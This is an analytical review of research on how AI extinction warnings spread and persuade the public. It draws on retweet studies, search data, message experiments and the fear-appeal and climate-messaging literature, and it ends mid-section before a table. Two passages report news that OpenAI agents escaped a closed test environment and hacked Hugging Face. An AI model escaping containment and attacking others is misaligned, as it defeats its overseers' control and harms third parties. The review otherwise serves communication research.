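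The best-known finding about sharing concerns "moral-emotional" words such as "kill," "protest" and "compassion," which express both a moral judgment and a feeling. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues studied several hundred thousand tweets about same-sex marriage, gun control and climate change. They reported that each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets.

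Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, got the same result from the same tweets. They then tried the method on six other collections of tweets, on subjects including COVID-19, #MeToo and Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six. In one of these, the COVID-19 tweets, the effect disappeared once they adjusted for factors such as the poster's follower count.

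For comparison, Burton and colleagues invented an absurd theory, "XYZ contagion," according to which tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. It passed the test in four of the six collections, and in five of the six, counting those letters predicted retweets better than counting moral-emotional words. Most tweets get no retweets and a few get 100,000, so a handful of posts can decide the result for a whole collection. Researchers also have to choose which of those posts to drop and what to adjust for, and Burton and colleagues showed that different defensible choices can make the effect appear, disappear or change direction.

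Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, addressed part of this criticism. They registered their methods in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to choose methods that suit their results, and repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%.

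So the pattern is probably real but smaller than it first looked. It is still a correlation, and more data can't change that. People who write "kill" and "shame" in their tweets may differ from other people in what they write about, how angry their followers are and how often those followers retweet anything. The Twitter data doesn't rule out these explanations, as Upworthy's random assignment does.

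Nearly all of this research is about political quarrels, where negative language seems to spread well. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter*, for example, examined tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in 2014, and found that negative wording predicted more retweets while positive wording made no difference. Messages about scientific research may spread differently. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined tweets that mentioned research articles about the virus. Each extra positive word was associated with a 7.5% higher retweet rate. Negative words had no detectable effect, though the margin of error allows for a modest effect in either direction. People may have had enough bad news already during the pandemic, but this study is the closest of these to a scientist talking about findings,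 and it does not support the idea that negative messages spread best.

### Alarm, exaggeration and the factor of five

None of these studies measured exaggeration. For someone who thinks the risk is 10%, "AI could kill all humans" is accurate and "AI will kill all humans" is hyperbole. But a program that counts moral-emotional words gives both sentences the same score, because it counts "kill" and ignores "could" and "will." The word counts are therefore at most evidence that strong language helps a message spread. They don't show whether dropping the "could" helps, although there is separate evidence that forecasts with no stated uncertainty are more visible online.

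The size of the effects also matters. If they compound, so that two words at 12% each give about 25% more sharing, a post would need about 14 extra moral-emotional words to reach five times as many people. At Upworthy's 2.3% per negative word, a headline would need about 71 extra negative words, nearly five times the length of the average headline.

If exaggeration adds only 12% to a warning's reach and still halves belief, multiplying reach by belief gives the exaggerated warning a score of 1.12 × 0.5 = 0.56, against 1 for the careful one. The exaggerator is behind from the first warning, before any predicted date has passed. He would break even only if he lost no more than about 11% of his audience's belief.

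This calculation probably underestimates how much alarm helps, because a message's effect depends on more than a count of its words. For one Upworthy story, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work had a click rate of 0.92%, more than four times the 0.21% for a headline that asked people who support the troops to sacrifice 12 minutes. A factor of five therefore isn't absurd. But this is one pair out of thousands, and the more successful headline also gave people a more concrete idea of what the story was about, which a scientist can do without exaggerating.

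Clicks and shares are no better evidence of belief than view counts. A person may share "AI will kill everyone" to warn friends or to make fun of the claim.

### What platforms choose to show

A post's audience also depends on the platform's ranking system, which selects what appears in people's feeds. In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel attribute the spread of moralised content to motivation, attention and design. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* explains that, in this model, people share such content to reinforce their group's identity, the content attracts attention, and design features such as likes and ranking algorithms strengthen both tendencies.

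Facebook is the usual example of a platform whose ranking system favoured outrage. In 2018 it began favouring posts from friends and family to make the site more pleasant, but staff wrote in internal memos that the new system "rewarded outrage," according to the behavioural science consultancy The Decision Lab. Platforms change their ranking systems often, so neither Facebook in 2018 nor Twitter at the time of the early retweet studies is a reliable guide to how X treated a post about extinction in September 2026.

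Ranking also makes the retweet studies harder to interpret. If a platform shows angry posts to more people, those posts will collect more retweets even if each reader is no more likely to share them. A change in the ranking could then shrink or eliminate the effect without any change in human psychology. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants an audience, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the same words would work in a newspaper or a Senate hearing.

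Luck also affects which posts spread. Lichtenberg points out that a post can spread widely because of when the algorithm picked it up or which accounts shared it first. An earlier post with the same substance may have reached few people.

### What people search for

Searching for a phrase takes a little more effort than scrolling past a post, so it is some evidence of interest. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used Google Trends to track worldwide searches for three phrases from August 2021 to September 2025.

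Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout but grew a little, peaking in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Many leading AI scientists signed it. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI suicide" had much larger peaks, which matched news coverage of three deaths that followed conversations with chatbots: a Belgian man in 2023, a 14-year-old boy from Florida in 2024 and a 16-year-old boy from California in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with coverage of the third death.

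Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that warnings of extinction have not made the public want regulation, but that stories of present harm can. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and the results of their own message test are consistent with this advice. They suggest this is because a parent can easily imagine losing a child, while nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

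The search data only weakly support this. Google Trends reports a phrase's share of all searches, so its line can rise without more people searching for it, as the marketing agency Assertive Media points out. Google also scales each chart to its highest point, which makes a rare phrase look flat beside a popular one. "AI extinction" is also an odd search phrase, and a frightened person might well search instead for "will AI kill us" or the name of a scientist they just saw on television. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves call the data illustrative and warn that search patterns are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

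Searches for "AI extinction" had a small second peak in mid-August 2025, which they treat as incidental because it came with the surge in searches about suicide. They may be right, but the peak could also be evidence against their reading, since it would be expected if a concrete harm led some people to wonder about larger ones. If so, attention to each subject increases attention to the other, and campaigners need not choose between them.

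### The warnings that nobody noticed

Studying only the warnings that became famous can badly mislead people about how to warn others. Suppose scientists publish 10,000 alarming posts and 1,000 careful ones, and one post in every thousand goes viral whatever its tone. Ten alarming posts and one careful one will go viral. Anyone who looks only at those eleven will conclude that alarm works ten times as well, even though tone made no difference.

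To learn what makes messages spread, researchers also have to study the ones that didn't. Even good datasets leave some of these out. One of the six collections that Burton and colleagues used contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could help explain why some successful tweets did better than others, but not why most tweets fail. Upworthy's records include headlines that lost in tests, but not those that editors rejected before testing.

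The recent history of AI warnings shows how much an audience can change while the message stays the same. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, said that public discussion of extinction had flourished a few years earlier and then stopped, though Nate Soares had not moved on from the subject. Less than six months later, Coxon had resigned, Hubinger had given an estimate of more than 10%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was reporting an online panic.

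Others had already given estimates as high as Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%. Axios suggests that people outside the laboratories heard the figure as a safety alarm, while among researchers 10% can be shorthand for "we are very unsure."

But earlier audiences could have heard Hinton's figure that way too, so this doesn't explain the timing. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thinks the difference was that people were already much more afraid. She quotes her colleague Emily Forlini, who pointed to recent news that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That gave the public a real example of an AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Forlini also mentioned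 worries about jobs and data centres, and Coxon's media tour, which began the day he posted.

Journalists offered these explanations after the event, and nobody can test what would have happened in September 2026 without the Hugging Face hack. The explanations fit the second stage of Downs's cycle, when a dramatic event alarms the public. They also suggest that a scientist's choice of adjectives matters less than what has been in the news that month. As far as anyone knows, Hubinger's post spread without any exaggeration. But it is a single case, noticed because it spread, and equally plain estimates from less prominent researchers may have gone unnoticed.

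## Experiments with AI risk messages

View counts and retweets can't show whether a message persuaded anyone. To find out, researchers assign messages to people at random, as Upworthy did with its headlines, and then ask everyone the same questions. These experiments are somewhat unrealistic, because researchers often pay participants to read messages they might otherwise have scrolled past, and usually ask for reactions within minutes.

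### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction talk often say it distracts people from harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." A week later, as Price recounts, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that people who worry about extinction obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others." Ball's complaint about fraud and deepfakes is a later version of the same objection. If the objection is right, people who read about extinction should become less worried about present harms.

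Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group, which read nothing, each participant read five news headlines with their opening lines, all on one theme: AI catastrophes, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years and how much it would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

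The table gives the effect of the catastrophic headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69, and about three of those would pass the usual significance threshold by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
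|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

The headlines made catastrophe seem modestly more possible, roughly as if one reader in four had moved up one answer on a five-point scale. When the question used a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

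Only the 0.42-point fall supports the objection that extinction headlines distract readers, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June study found a small change in the opposite direction. A rough average of the two results is a fall of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction is small. Whatever they had read, participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

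This is good evidence against the idea that frightened readers stop caring about deepfakes, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited days for hearings, so extinction could push out other subjects even if no individual voter became less worried about them. Nobody in these experiments had to choose between subjects in that way. Hoes was careful to say in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. The experiments are also not evidence for or against Marcus's related charge that talk of all-powerful AI is free advertising for the companies.

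Even the effect on concern may not mean that readers became more afraid of AI. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that it might mix up likelihood and impact. A reader could give a higher answer only because she now thinks AI is more powerful.

### One victim or many

For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward worked with Noetel and other colleagues to test whether it matters that headlines about the end of humanity don't name anyone who gets hurt. The team wrote short stories about four AI risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. ChatGPT produced the first drafts, and the researchers edited them to match in length and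 tone. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story, and the researchers measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

Every story raised concern, and the versions with one victim raised it slightly more (a regression coefficient of 0.06). Ward, Noetel and colleagues also asked participants how vivid the story was and how controllable the risk seemed. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06, and perceived control for almost none of it. This suggests that vividness raises concern, but the researchers measured vividness rather than assigning it at random. Something else, such as sympathy for the victim, could have made the one-victim stories both more vivid and more worrying.

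The most compelling of the four stories was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others drew on real news reports. So scientists can make a catastrophe vivid before it happens, and they can do this without exaggerating if they say the case is imaginary and give their estimate of the risk. None of the stories was about extinction, though, and an event that kills everyone is hard to convey through the story of one victim.

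### What people say would make them act

The experiments so far measured beliefs and worries. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would get people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

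They used maximum difference scaling, or best-worst choice. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly picked messages, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. The average respondent saw each message a little over three times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the percentage of times people picked it as worst from the percentage of times they picked it as best, so a message with 30% best and 20% worst gets +10. The method stops people from giving every message top marks, which they tend to do when they rate messages one at a time.

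Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. Those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A best-worst ranking is relative, so one of the 18 messages would finish last even if all of them were highly motivating. The result shows that Americans found warnings of extinction less compelling than messages about jobs, but not that the warnings left people indifferent or put them off. The ranking also relies on what people said would motivate them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is surprising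 given that jobs was the winning theme in a test about political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more than tactics such as telling a story or citing a consensus, but they tested only three messages per theme, so they can't be very sure. One line in the mental health group, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that the theme's average rose to zero when they left it out. A single clumsy sentence could also have lowered the average for the existential risk theme. The test provides little evidence about exaggeration, because it mainly compared messages on different subjects rather than stronger and weaker claims about the same subject.

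The responses also date from October 2025, before the odds of extinction became, according to Axios, "a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people" in September 2026. Many respondents were ranking an idea they had barely come across.

A later British trial with a better design got a similar result. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, proposed the work in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request for about $53,000. The group planned to give people messages about different AI harms and measure both what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition. In the trial, which the group published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about randomly assigned AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

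More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so these people did more than give agreeable answers to a survey. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which is a problem for anyone whose message mainly produces fear. Results on jobs differed between the two studies, with jobs ranking first among Americans but well behind the environment among Britons. In both studies, warning about extinction was a poor way to get the general public to act.

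Both results are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can make someone think AI is more dangerous without giving her a reason to write to her representative.

### Why extinction may be a weak theme

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, and some fit the evidence better than others.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory in social psychology, people reminded that they will die protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and pushing the reminder away. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then catch people's attention, but most of them would dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people who work on AI safety are unusually able to take in such messages, which would make them bad judges of how the messages affect everyone else.

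Their own results fit this explanation badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though both bring mass death to mind. When their focus groups discussed children, participants kept mentioning two teenagers who had killed themselves. Hoes and Gilardi's readers thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe after reading about one, so they did not avoid the subject either.

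The second explanation is that people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. If a quantity doubles every year, after ten years it is 1,024 times its original size, but someone who assumes it will keep growing by the first year's amount expects it to be 11 times as large. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development, feels unrealistic to the public. This may well explain why people doubt short deadlines. It explains less well why they would respond weakly to a plain estimate like Hubinger's, which people can understand without picturing a growth curve.

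The third is the self-reference effect. People remember information better and take more interest in it when they can connect it to their own lives. People who try to imagine an AI takeover tend to think of *The Terminator*, which makes the subject seem like fiction. An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though its audience had never been through one. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

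Experiments on other topics give this third explanation some support. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different government policies. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and with 894 people on attacks on satellites. Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same topic did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively.

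The effects on policy opinions were less consistent. The personal story shifted opinions about satellites by 0.54 standard deviations more than the expert's did. For science funding the difference was only 0.16, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from that of writing about something unrelated. So people can come to feel that a risk is much closer without much change in what they want the government to do.

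Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three explanations from research on other topics and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. People may also simply think other problems matter more, which need not involve fear of death or difficulty with numbers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons given by Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other priorities mattered more, and they mentioned climate change especially often.

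If the main obstacle is that people can't relate extinction to anything they know, speakers might do better to work up to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages. The account that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and only then to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report testing the same material in another order, so the order may not be why it worked. But the result suggests that campaigners can include catastrophe without leading with it, a middle course between Soares's advice and that of his critics.

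### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares gave a public talk at Harvard University on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported its effect on the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that AI systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

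Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies faced little interference. They were asked before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose among seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to their midpoints, so any median above the 40 to 60% range had to be at least 70%. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

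Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard "a little" about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but concede that two people are not a trend. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

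The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The audience's median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Forty people answered the first survey but can't be matched to the second, and if any of them walked out in irritation, the results don't include their reaction. Those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

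Still, the results suggest that listeners became surer of their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among people who had known little about this disputed question, confidence rose by 0.80 in an hour, and their estimates rose too. People whose estimates went up also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. That may be right, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument would produce the same pattern. Even a speaker who is careful not to sound too certain can't count on the audience to be equally careful.

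Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot with similar weaknesses. He gave each of 100 Americans, including 20 of his friends and relatives, one of four short explanations of catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. He had no control group either, and he asked people whether the text had changed their minds, which makes a yes more likely. A story about gradually losing control to AI had the highest average score, but with about 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

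### Wording, certainty and trust

The closest thing to a test of wording is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Critics often accuse people who write about AI of hyping it by describing it in human terms. Hou and colleagues made two versions of published articles, one with such terms (nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do") and one without (nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them"). Between January and May 2026, several hundred Americans read seven or eight pages in one style or the other. The style made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, on job losses or on whether AI does more good than harm.

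A further 97 people read a set of articles that the researchers labelled "Doomsday." One passage warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" and that time was running out. These readers' views changed substantially. Hou and colleagues included this group only to check that a single reading could change anyone's mind, and its articles differed from the others in almost every way, so the result doesn't show which differences mattered. But the contrast suggests that a text's claims matter more than its style. This gives scientists reason to doubt that small changes of vocabulary will do much for their message, but it doesn't show what happens when they make bigger claims.

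Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the certainty or predicted date of an AI warning and then measures trust in the person who gave it. This is the central gap in the research. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, and Hou and colleagues asked five groups of questions, but neither study measured trust in a speaker. The main argument against hyperbole is that it damages speakers' credibility. An experiment that measures only concern will miss any such damage and make exaggeration look better than it is.

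The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could show participants a warning from a fictional scientist. Half would read that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and the other half that one will certainly happen by 2030. Some participants in each half would also learn that the scientist had once predicted a disaster by 2025. Everyone would then say how worried they were and how honest and competent the scientist seemed.

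Researchers would need roughly 250 people in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as Hoes and Gilardi's, which was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This assumes a standard deviation of one point. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 respondents, so at the same rate the experiment would cost about $1,600.

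## Experiments on fear, certainty and trust in health and climate messages

There is much more evidence on subjects other than AI. Psychologists have run experiments on frightening health messages for about sixty years and on climate messages more recently. Most of the health experiments study fear appeals, which try to persuade people by describing a threat to them, usually something like lung cancer. The message usually also tells people how to avoid the threat. Some of the climate experiments ask people to write to politicians or give money, which is closer to what AI scientists want from the public.

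### Fear with and without a remedy

In 1992 the communications scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why fear appeals worked in some studies and failed in others. In this model, a person who hears a frightening message judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to her. She also judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would reduce the threat and whether she could carry it out.

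If the threat seems trivial to a person, she ignores the message. If it seems serious and she thinks the remedy will work, she tries to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. But if it seems serious and she thinks nothing will help, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide that the speaker is exaggerating, or get annoyed with whoever raised it. A reader who learns that AI might kill everyone, and can't see what to do about it, may well respond in this last way.

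The largest test of such ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled earlier results from 248 samples in 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average person who got the frightening message therefore scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

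Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, as Witte's model predicts. Those without one were weaker but did not backfire on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested many other conditions under which fear was expected to do harm, and found none in which it did.

Individual experiments vary a lot around these averages. In an antismoking study by Wong and Cappella (2009), the threat had no effect (−0.01) on the 277 people who read a weak efficacy message and a large effect (0.81) on the 278 who read a strong one. In a much smaller study by Ordoñana and colleagues from the same year, the threat had about the same effect with an efficacy message as without one.

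The meta-analysis also found that high fear worked no worse than moderate fear, but it found only partial support for the idea that high fear works better. Some psychologists had argued that moderate fear should work best because people shut out very frightening messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this using only studies that had compared several levels of fear, because one researcher's "moderate" may be another's "low." A scientist whose honest account is already frightening may therefore gain little by exaggerating the danger.

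Nor did they find support for the predictions they tested from terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues used to explain why warnings of extinction do badly. The theory implies that mentioning death should weaken a message that asks people to give up something they take pride in, such as a tan. Of the 248 samples, 89 involved messages that used the word "death," and the predicted pattern did not appear. If extinction is a weak theme for campaigners, squeamishness about death is probably not the main reason. (These messages were about one person's death, though, and people may react differently to the death of everyone.)

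Three of the pooled experiments varied how credible the source was. In Fukada's 1975 experiment on Japanese women, a fear appeal with a strong efficacy message had an effect of 0.89 when it came from a credible source and 0.31 from a less credible one. With a weak efficacy message, the effects were 0.58 and −0.19. Each figure comes from only 76 women. Umeh (2012) found a smaller difference in the same direction, while a study by de Hoog and colleagues, with 30 people per comparison, found the reverse. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a scientist who damages her credibility to sound more frightening may also make her fear appeal less effective.

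Not everyone accepts the optimistic reading of this research. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute that a critical review by Gerjo Kok and colleagues recently revived. The critics argue that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in very rare cases. At least seven groups of researchers published comments on their conclusions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

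Part of the dispute is over whether to judge fear appeals by people's attitudes and intentions or by what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes to vaccines and intentions to get them. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and adding a fear appeal to its flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many did. Tannenbaum and colleagues did find a positive effect on behaviour across their whole collection, but only 9% of the articles were unpublished. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true average effect may be lower than 0.29.

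### Dire messages about the climate

People who say that dire warnings backfire often rely on two experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Feinberg and Willer suspected that frightening messages threaten people's belief that the world is fair. If so, people who hold that belief most strongly should respond by denying the danger.

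Researchers first measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world, using statements such as "people get what they deserve." Half the students then read an article about global warming that ended with apocalyptic consequences. The other half read one that opened with the same facts but ended with possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions became more open to the evidence.

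The second experiment used 45 volunteers recruited online. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail," while the others got sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail," according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. All of them then watched a video in which global warming put children in danger. Those who had read that justice prevails were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to cut their own emissions.

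This is much weaker evidence of backfire than its reputation suggests. The second experiment shows that a belief in justice changes how people take a warning, but everyone saw the same frightening video, so it can't show whether a calmer one would have made them less sceptical. The samples were also tiny. With about 22 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least around 0.85 standard deviations, almost three times the average in the fear-appeal research.

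In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues wrote that Feinberg and Willer's two original experiments were too small to be reliable and that public opinion had changed since. They proposed repeating the experiments with 6,860 people. The proposal contains no results, and two small experiments that the researchers themselves wanted to redo should be treated as weak evidence.

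A 2018 study by Chris Skurka and colleagues found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and become more willing to take part in activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the study in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, using the same materials and a similar sample, and found neither effect.

### Sharing is easier than acting

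*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the biggest experiment on gloomy messages. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise used what they call "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Others asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future, or told them how many scientists agree about climate change.

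Afterwards everyone answered questions about their belief in climate change, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. They could also get real trees planted by doing a tedious task, which was to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page earned one tree, up to eight.

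The gloomy message's effect depended on which outcome the researchers measured. It increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise did, but people who had read it planted fewer trees than the control group. Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, it also reduced support for climate policy, even though it made sceptics more willing to share.

Participants were offering to share a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy would reduce emissions, so the sharing result isn't quite evidence that gloomy posts spread. Fear apparently made them more willing to pass on something useful, which is good news for scientists who follow a warning with a practical suggestion.

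The gloomy message may have reduced tree planting by making people feel that a few trees would make no difference, which is roughly what Witte's model would predict. Or it may just have used up their patience, since the exercises that reduced planting were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other exercises increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained. The researchers say both explanations could be true.

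Tree planting is also an odd way to test messages meant to win support for new laws. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) measured actions closer to politics in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*. They gave 31,324 Americans either one of 17 short exercises or a video about tying knots. Participants could then sign a petition, donate money or write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered, among other actions.

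The most consistently successful exercise described campaigns that had won, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in getting climate policies into the Inflation Reduction Act, and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised scores by 10 percentage points on an index of public activities, such as joining groups and attending marches, and by 6 percentage points on an index of political action. Follow-up analyses suggested that most of the effect came from making people think they could achieve something together, a belief researchers call collective efficacy.

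Another exercise warned of stronger hurricanes, droughts and "incredible heat waves," said that children and the poor would suffer most, and offered solutions. Under Witte's model, this combination of threat and efficacy should have made it a strong message, but it did less well. However, it also talked about injustice, and nobody read a version without the fear, so the comparison can't show that fear made the message less effective.

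The exercise that most increased letter-writing to a representative presented protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which is equivalent to an increase from 41% of people, the share in the control group, to about 47%. That is a useful gain for a few minutes of reading, and it came from appealing to what people already valued. Goldwert and colleagues tried to test whether any of the exercises' effects lasted two weeks, but only about a quarter of the participants came back, too few to tell.

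Another large experiment found even smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten shifted several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. The same team had earlier retested three highly cited strategies on a total of 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. Scientists who worry about whether to sound alarming may be overestimating how much effect any short message can have.

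### Stating the uncertainty

Schneider's dilemma depends on the assumption that caveats reduce a scientist's influence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested part of this assumption in five experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only the figure, 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added, in words, that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower."

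The table shows the average trust that people in each group expressed, across all three topics. Higher scores mean more trust.

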